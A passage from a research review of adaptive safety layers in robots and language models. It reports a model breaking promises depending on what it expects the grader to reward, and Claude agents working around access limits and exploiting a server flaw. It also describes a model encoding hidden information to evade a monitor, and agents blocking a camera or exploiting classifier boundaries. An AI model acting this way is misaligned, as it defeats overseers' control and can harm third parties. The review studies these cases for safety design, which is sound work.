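$R$ is how often a copy's code has some feature $f$, such as double quotation marks. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second term, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. A model that ignores both parties' preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows users' preferences over the grader's has a negative gap.

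The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They pitted the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another on three neutral points of coding style, which required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

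The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), mentions that in some of those tasks the model had to decide whether to disable an oversight monitor. But the researchers used these scenarios only to count things like quotation marks, and did not use the decisions.

### A promise that depended on the grader

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version swapped these demands.

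| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading anything, but almost never after reading that the grader rewards honesty. So the table shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward, but not that training made the model less honest overall. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

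The promise resembles a permission setting, but nothing enforced it, so the model ignored a rule rather than weakening a mechanism. The way the behaviour changed is still relevant to safety layers. During the retraining, no grader rewarded these copies for breaking promises. They had only read about what a grader would reward. The delivery robot's planner has to lower its gain and take the shortcut before it can learn that this earns more reward, but a reward-seeking language model might weaken its safety layer at the first opportunity because it expects to benefit. Conversely, a model that had read that its grader punishes tampering would probably leave the layer alone, at least while it expected to be graded.

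### How far to trust the measurement

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the grader and leadership copies on all four sets of tasks. It correctly identified the user copy on only one set. On the others, that copy leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in the same model without that training, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

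The evidence for the trend over the course of training comes from a single run of one model, with mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none that accounted for the results. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* an attempt to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the trend is general, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure extensively before it worked and warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

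Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from another company's models. Anthropic found that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned. Awareness of a grader doesn't by itself show that the model was trying to satisfy it. A second finding, on Claude Fable 5, goes a little further, because suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training.

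A model that follows its grader may have a final goal other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward seeking and carry different risks. The grader experiments could not separate all of these motives, because a model that pleases its grader because its goal is reward and one that does so to avoid being retrained would both have a large gap.

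### Why varied training might favour the general strategy

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It describes the training pressures behind each change as quantities that researchers can measure and compare. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

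Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 episodes, divided equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, the same trick can earn reward in only ten. A model that infers what each grader rewards and produces it can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases. More variety doesn't increase the reward for this general strategy, but it greatly reduces the reward available to the narrow tricks that compete with it.

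*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in an earlier toy model, where enough extra variety makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

Doing each task as the developers intended is also a strategy that works everywhere, so variety alone doesn't explain why a model would come to favour what graders reward over what its developers intended. The graders must also reward something other than the intended behaviour often enough for the difference to matter. If they do, a model could learn a general strategy of pursuing reward and apply it to a safety layer that appeared nowhere in its training. Mohammad and Bezzo's robots, by contrast, trained on one kind of obstacle course with one reward, and whatever they learned about alpha is specific to that setting.

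It is less clear whether the strategy would then lead a model to satisfy its safety layer or get around it. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as one kind of grader, and a model that treats its safety layer as a grader would try to satisfy it. But if the model treats the layer as an obstacle to finishing its task, it has a reason to get around it.

### Claude's workarounds

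Recent AI agents do sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes things that the company's Claude models did on real websites and servers without anybody intending it. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The cases fall into four groups:

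- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that required an access token or a fee;
- getting past limits in the tool that Claude used to fetch web pages.

The last group is the closest to an indirect bypass. The limits were part of the agent's own equipment and stayed in place, but Claude found requests that they did not stop. In a robot, this would be a bypass through context. The tokens and fees are a looser match because they are meant to protect data from anyone without permission, not to keep an AI agent safe.

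Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. That looks more like a missing safeguard than one the model evaded, so the parallel with a planner weakening its own reflexes is even looser here.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than four incidents it had reported earlier, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake, not the models' own actions, had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described it as a simulation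 without internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

After the October findings, Anthropic notified each government agency involved. It also cut off live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). This removes the opportunity for such workarounds without changing the tendency to attempt them.

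The incidents show how the models behaved but provide little evidence of their motives. A model that has learned to finish tasks may treat a refused request as an error to fix, like a broken link, without considering a grader. Linking the workarounds to reward-seeking would require changing what the model expects the grader to reward and checking whether the workarounds become more or less common, as Højmark and colleagues did with the promise.

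### Keeping away from the classifier's boundary

Developers can also train a language model with its safety filter in the loop, as Wu and colleagues did with their robots. The obvious way is to penalise the model whenever the filter blocks an answer. Ball and Haupt argue that this often pushes answers towards the decision boundary, where the filter is least reliable. With a threshold of 0.5, a slight rewording can lower an answer's score from 0.55 to 0.49 and get it through, though it may be almost as harmful as before.

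They work out what an answer is worth to the whole system, counting both the user and society:

$$\begin{cases} u - t & \text{if } t < \tau \text{ (shown)} \\ -(1-t)\lambda & \text{if } t \ge \tau \text{ (blocked)} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the answer's usefulness, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for blocking a safe answer. With $u$ and $\lambda$ both at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, an answer scored 0.1 is worth 0.9, and one scored 0.45 is worth 0.55. The filter blocks an answer scored 0.55, which gives a value of −0.45. At 0.95 the value is only −0.05, because the filter is almost certainly right to block, so the worst answers for the system are those just above the threshold.

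Their method, Boundary Guidance, turns this into a reward by combining a usefulness score from one model with a bonus for answers that the classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, can confidently label safe or unsafe. They tuned four open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 7,880 prompts, including ordinary prompts, harmful ones and ones designed to trick a model into harmful answers. They also tried a reward based only on the classifier's confidence, and another that depended on the prompt. When the classifier flagged the prompt, this last reward favored more blatantly unsafe answers, which the classifier should catch more easily.

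GPT-4.1 then rated the answers to 1,000 new prompts, always with a filter in place. Each cell gives helpfulness (1 to 4), then harmfulness (0 to 3).

| Model | Before tuning | Boundary Guidance | Classifier only | Prompt-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 1.88 / 0.27 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.48 / 0.29 |
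| Gemma, 9 billion | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.41 / 0.16 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.52 / 0.27 |

Boundary Guidance made all four systems less harmful. Helpfulness rose or held steady in three of them and fell by 0.05 in the largest model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Satisfying the classifier instead of being safe

GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training, so its ratings measure harm independently of the classifier. They suggest that these models did more than learn to score well with Llama Guard. However, GPT-4.1 rated the output after filtering, so its ratings can't distinguish a model that writes safer answers from a filter that catches more of the unsafe ones.

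The other two rewards show how the same signal can go wrong. When the reward came only from the classifier, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, which was an easy way to get a confident "safe" rating. The prompt-dependent reward did more damage because it trained the models not to refuse harmful requests, on the assumption that the filter would catch the results. The filter did block far more of the largest model's answers, 305 of 1,000 compared with 33 before, but it missed some, including one that gave tips for cheating in a mathematics exam. Like the *Snake* agents that had trained with a shield, these models had come to rely on a safety layer that sometimes fails.

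The main reward has a milder form of the same problem. As printed, it adds $t$ to the usefulness score when $t$ is at least 0.5 and subtracts it otherwise. If two answers are equally useful, one with $t = 0.95$, which is almost certainly unsafe, therefore earns a full point more than one with $t = 0.05$. The models don't seem to have exploited this on a large scale. If they had, many more answers would have been blocked and the systems would have become less helpful, as happened with the prompt-dependent reward.

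Harmful text that the classifier confidently rates as safe is a different danger, because the filter lets it through. Boundary Guidance rewards confidence, so it can't penalise a confident mistake. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method relies on the classifier being more accurate far from its boundary than near it. The *Road Runner* agent found exceptions of this kind, but it had millions of frames to search in. These language models went through their prompts once, wrote answers of at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), and were penalised for drifting far from their original behaviour. Longer training, longer answers or a weaker penalty would give a model more opportunity to find the classifier's confident mistakes. It could do so without access to the threshold, which stayed fixed throughout. Detecting this would require a second judge that reads the unfiltered answers and was never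 used in the reward.

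## Designs that limit the planner's control, and what they cost

A designer can close two of the three indirect routes by preventing the planner from changing the gain and the threshold, as Ball and Haupt did with their classifier. But fixed settings lose the benefits of adjustment and leave the context route open. Several recent designs try to keep some adaptability while limiting how the planner can change the settings.

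### A reflex that checks every small step

Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025), in *Bresa*, built a reflex for a robot arm that feels its way through a maze without a camera. The planner chooses the arm's stiffness and a movement of up to 3 cm. A controller splits the movement into small steps, and before each step a neural network estimates the risk that the contact force will exceed 30 newtons. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the controller drops the rest of the movement and a separate recovery policy takes over. The researchers compared this with a system that checked the risk only once per planned movement, so it could not react if the arm met an obstacle halfway.

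On average, the arm with the reflex got through the maze in 82 of 500 training episodes and broke the force limit in 166. The comparison system succeeded in 11 and broke the limit in 271. The best of twelve trained versions succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated test runs, with two violations. After further training, it succeeded in all ten runs on a real arm, including some with added obstacles or a person pushing the arm. The reflex reduces violations but cannot rule them out, since a third of the training episodes still contained one.

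The planner cannot change the threshold, and the check at every step can catch a danger that arises partway through a movement that looked safe as a whole. The planner can still influence the context, because the risk network keeps learning from movements the planner chose, and these affect which dangers it learns to recognise. The planner also sets the arm's stiffness, between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks a 3 cm movement, the softest arm pushes with about 9 newtons and the stiffest with about 30, which is the force limit. The network receives the stiffness as part of the action, so its risk estimate can reflect this difference. A planner that softened the arm near walls would reduce the real danger, as its designers would hope.

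### Keeping reward out of the layer's training

FAITH, the system that Zhang and colleagues (a different team) trained on a simulated humanoid, goes further in separating the two jobs. A network called the safety critic, $Q$, predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter receives a proposed action $a$ in state $s$ and learns to output an action $a'$ that minimises

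$$\|a' - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q(s,a') + \delta\big).$$

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises predicted harm. The designers set the weight $\lambda$, which acts much like a gain, and the margin $\delta$, which acts much like a threshold. The task policy learns from reward alone. The filter's formula contains no reward, so the filter cannot improve its score by letting the robot do better at its task.

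One experiment shows what a planner could gain by setting $\lambda$ itself. A point moves along a line and is safe between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. With the designers' $\lambda$, every run that could stay safe did so, and the average return was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of the best possible safe controller. When the researchers cut the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter, only 0.01% of runs stayed safe and the return rose to −208.2. Training on return would therefore have favoured a lower $\lambda$. The experiment also tests a learned filter against a reward that favours violations, a test Wu and colleagues had not run on their robots. The setup is very simple, though, and the researchers reported the safest of three late versions from each training run.

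The task policy still determines which states the robot visits, and the critic learns from those states. When the researchers replaced the backup policy's data with more data from the task policy, the share of safe runs on the line fell from 100% to 84% on average, with large differences between training runs. In a benchmark with a simulated car, it fell from 100% to 98%. This is probably because the critic then had to evaluate actions unlike those in its training data. So a planner with no access to the filter's settings can still make the filter worse through the data it generates.

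Separating the objectives also means that the design can accept a large loss in performance for a small gain in safety. When the researchers pushed the humanoid hard, it stayed clear of the protected area in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the safest of the older filters. Its return was 80 instead of 116, because it often gave up its balance and fell away from the area. Falling is the right choice when the area contains a person, but not when it contains something unimportant, such as a cardboard box.

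### A ceiling taken from the strength of the material

In both of these systems, somebody had to choose the limit. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, derives it from the stress at which the body's material begins to fail. His main example is a simulated floor layer whose knee wears out. Each year, the worker divides the time among eight kinds of working day so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j a_j y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j c_j \le \tau,$$

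where $a_j$ is the share of time spent on work $j$, $y_j$ is its expected output and $c_j$ is the damage signal the worker remembers from it. To get the ceiling $\tau$, Maass takes the signal that a fresh knee produces under the usual mix of work and multiplies it by the ratio of the stress at which cartilage starts to fail to its peak stress. This gives 0.38.

The planner receives only the signal, not the state of the cartilage. The signal rises with both load and existing wear, so the same work produces a stronger signal in a worn knee. In practice, the limit becomes stricter as the knee wears, even though the ceiling stays the same.

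The table gives averages over 2,000 simulated knees.

| How the worker plans | Career ends at age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Uses only the latest signal | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Remembers the signal from each kind of work | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With the remembered signal, 69% of the knees lasted longer than with no signal and none failed earlier, but 23% of workers produced less over their careers. Sparing the knee from the start gives the longest career, but it requires knowing in advance which work is gentlest.

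Memory matters because the signal exists only while the harmful work is going on. Suppose a worker does one job at a time and picks the best-paid one whose remembered signal is below 0.38. Kneeling pays 10 and produces a signal of 0.6, carrying pays 9 and produces 0.5, and measuring pays 6 and produces 0.1. Every untried job starts with a remembered signal of zero. A worker who remembers every job's signal tries kneeling, then carrying, then settles on measuring. A worker who remembers only the last job alternates between kneeling and carrying forever, because each seems harmless again while the worker is doing the other. In Maass's simulation, workers without memory returned to the heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a career, and workers with memory never did.

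The planner in this example can also bypass the reflex through context. Maass proves that when the ceiling starts to restrict the planner, it switches to the best-paid work for which it has no signal, however harmful that work is. Memory closes this gap one job at a time, and only after each job has harmed the knee.

The benefit depends heavily on the setting. A simulated care robot lasted 323 months with the signal and 51 without it, but adding memory shortened its life by 34 months. The robot could calculate from its motors how much wear every activity would cause, so it had no guesses about untried activities for memory to correct. When a work rule limited kneeling for everyone, adding the signal and memory shortened the average career by a year. A learned planner also gained much less, because training on many simulated knees had already taught it to spare the knee. The full system added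 only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54.

A planner cannot raise a ceiling set by the strength of cartilage. But the ceiling limits the signal, so weakening the signal would loosen the limit, much as descending modulation does in an animal. None of Maass's planners could weaken the signal.

### Loosening only on evidence

Maass's planner treats work it has no information about as harmless. By contrast, the shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defaults to the worst case for anything unknown and relaxes only when measurements justify it.

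One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. If its brakes can slow it by $B$ and a downhill slope takes away at most $F$ of that, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2(B-F))$ to stop from speed $v$. At 20 m/s, with $B$ at 1 m/s² and a worst-case $F$ of 0.5, that is 400 m. If measurements show that the slope takes away at most 0.1, the distance drops to 222 m, and the shield can let the train accelerate much closer to the stopping point. (The real shield also allows for the slope changing while the train brakes.) An expert proves once, before the train runs, that the shield is safe for every $F$ that is a true upper limit. Loosening the shield then means finding a lower $F$ that is still an upper limit.

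A learned policy decides which measurements to combine. If it gives $n$ of them equal weight, the upper limit on the slope's effect at position $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\omega_i + k\,|x - x_i|\big) + \frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\omega_i$ is the effect measured at position $x_i$, $k$ is the fastest rate at which the effect can change along the track, and $\sigma$ is the size of the measurement noise. The number $z_\varepsilon$ makes the chance that the limit is wrong at most $\varepsilon$. More measurements average out the noise, but including distant ones loosens the limit. The policy also chooses $\varepsilon$, which the system subtracts from a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. In most of the experiments this was one in ten million per episode. Once the budget runs out, the shield makes no further statistical updates,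 but it stays safe.

If these choices let the policy measure the slope twenty times and keep the most favourable reading, the limit would be wrong far more often than $\varepsilon$ allows. The system therefore lets the policy choose measurements by where the train made them, without seeing their values. It also bars the policy from reusing a measurement at a later control step, because by then the train's position may reveal something about the value. Within these rules, every choice the policy can make preserves the proof, so a bad choice can make the shield too strict or waste the budget, but it does not make the shield unsafe.

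The table compares the adaptive shield, a shield that keeps its worst-case assumptions, and no shield. The first three columns of numbers are average returns after training.

| Task | Worst-case shield | Adaptive shield | No shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly line | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 111 |
| Train on new, irregular tracks | 5.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 103 |
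| Train on new, smoother tracks | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing, but the adaptive one recovered most of the return that the worst-case one gave up. The robot at the river has a lamp and must find a bridge without knowing where it is. Its shield keeps the robot out of the whole river until it has seen the bridge, so with the worst-case shield it never learned to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge. The planner changed the context to loosen its shield, and it did so by collecting true information.

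The proof holds only if the equations of motion are right, the slope changes no faster than $k$, and the noise follows the stated distribution. If a sensor read too low on one stretch of track, the shield would loosen there without cause, and a planner rewarded for speed might learn to prefer that stretch. The approach also needs expert labour. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which a computer could complete 27 with little or no help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user would need less than an hour for each of the other five.

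### Training that ignores the planner's effect on the setting

A designer can train the planner to have no incentive to lower the gain, instead of restricting its access to the gain. Some of the algorithms in the theory section ignore overrides because of how they learn. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to remove the incentive deliberately for any part of the world that the designer marks as "delicate".

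Ordinary training scores an action $a$ by the return $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the state of the delicate part after that action. The method instead uses $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate part would have been in after a harmless default action $\bar a$. The score therefore leaves out the action's effect on the delicate part but still counts its other effects.

In their example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinarily trained agent pushes the person. Under the new objective, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing is worth nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the designer of the delivery robot marked the gain as delicate,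 lowering it would no longer make the shortcut look available, and the planner would take the long route for 6.

The agent still takes advantage of a change in the delicate part if the change happens for another reason. When 10% of its moves were random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. The delivery robot would likewise take the shortcut if a fault had lowered the gain.

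A planner trained this way can also still weaken its reflexes as a side effect. In a simulated recommender system, the researchers marked users' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Similarly, a robot might enter fog that blinds its sensors because the road there is shorter, even though its training gives it no reason to blind them.

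In adjustable safety layers, the method also removes the planner's incentive to tune the gain well. If alpha had been classed as delicate, Mohammad and Bezzo's policy would have earned no credit for lowering it at the entrance to a narrow channel. The method therefore suits settings that something other than the planner adjusts. Designers also need a simulator or extra assumptions, because experiments alone generally cannot identify effects that run through several time steps.

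*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that leaves room for useful tuning. It trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and ignores the rewards that actually follow. In one test, an agent on a grid earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole, a bypass through context. With MONA, the agent did not learn to do this, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and the overseer gives no credit for it.

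An overseer could approve a lower gain on a staircase and disapprove of one near a crowd. However, MONA doesn't prevent tricks that raise the reward within a single step. If the planner sets speed and gain in the same action, a lower gain raises both the speed and the reward in that step. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and the researchers don't recommend it for current systems.

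The overseer must also judge plans without seeing their results. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, which also appeared when the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions. MONA prevented the concealment, but it returned when approval was based on having a frozen model decide on the loan and scoring the outcome. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from this weakness, noting that the method may come closer to ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes.

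### A planner that may tighten but never loosen

A much simpler rule lets the planner make the layer stricter than a baseline but never looser. If the layer is safe at the baseline and at every stricter setting, the planner can't weaken it by changing its gain or threshold. But stricter settings can be unsafe, because braking hard on a staircase may cause a fall. The planner can also still weaken the layer by changing its context.

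The baseline is hard to choose because the planner can never go beyond it, so it has to be loose enough for the most demanding situation the robot will meet. The upper limit on alpha in Mohammad and Bezzo's robots is a baseline of this kind, and it still allows settings that are unsafe in some places. A stricter baseline protects better but may make some tasks impossible, as the worst-case shield did at the river. An even stronger rule would prevent the planner from ever undoing its own tightening, but it would have left Mohammad and Bezzo's robots with a low alpha after the first narrow channel.

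An animal with an injured leg illustrates when it is right to loosen a protective reflex. Suppose that being caught by a predator does 100 units of harm and running on the leg does 10. With a predator nearby, the animal gets caught half the time if it limps and a tenth of the time if it runs. Limping then does 50 units of harm on average and running does 20, so suppressing the protective response reduces the expected harm by 30 units. With no predator nearby, running does 10 units of harm and has no benefit. If the animal is unsure, it should run whenever the chance that a predator is nearby exceeds 25%.

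A tighten-only rule would keep the animal limping in every case. The animal would lose 30 each time it needed to run and save 10 each time it would have run needlessly. The rule is therefore worth having only if needless runs outnumber necessary ones by more than three to one.

For the delivery robot, the shortcut gains 4 units over the long way on an empty street. On a busy street, where the shortcut carries a 5% chance of a collision that does 1,000 units of harm, it loses 46 on average. The rule is therefore worth having unless the planner loosens the layer correctly at least about 11 or 12 times for every time it does so wrongly.

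A designer can avoid part of this drawback by letting the planner tighten the layer freely but allowing only something outside the planner's control to loosen it. In a hungry mouse, lack of food does the loosening. In a robot, a human operator could do it, or a shield that requires evidence, like the one Feng and colleagues built. The loosening should also expire, so that a setting meant for an emergency doesn't outlast it. The planner would still influence the information that reaches the operator or shield, and a robot rewarded for speed would benefit from anything that made an ordinary delivery look like an emergency.
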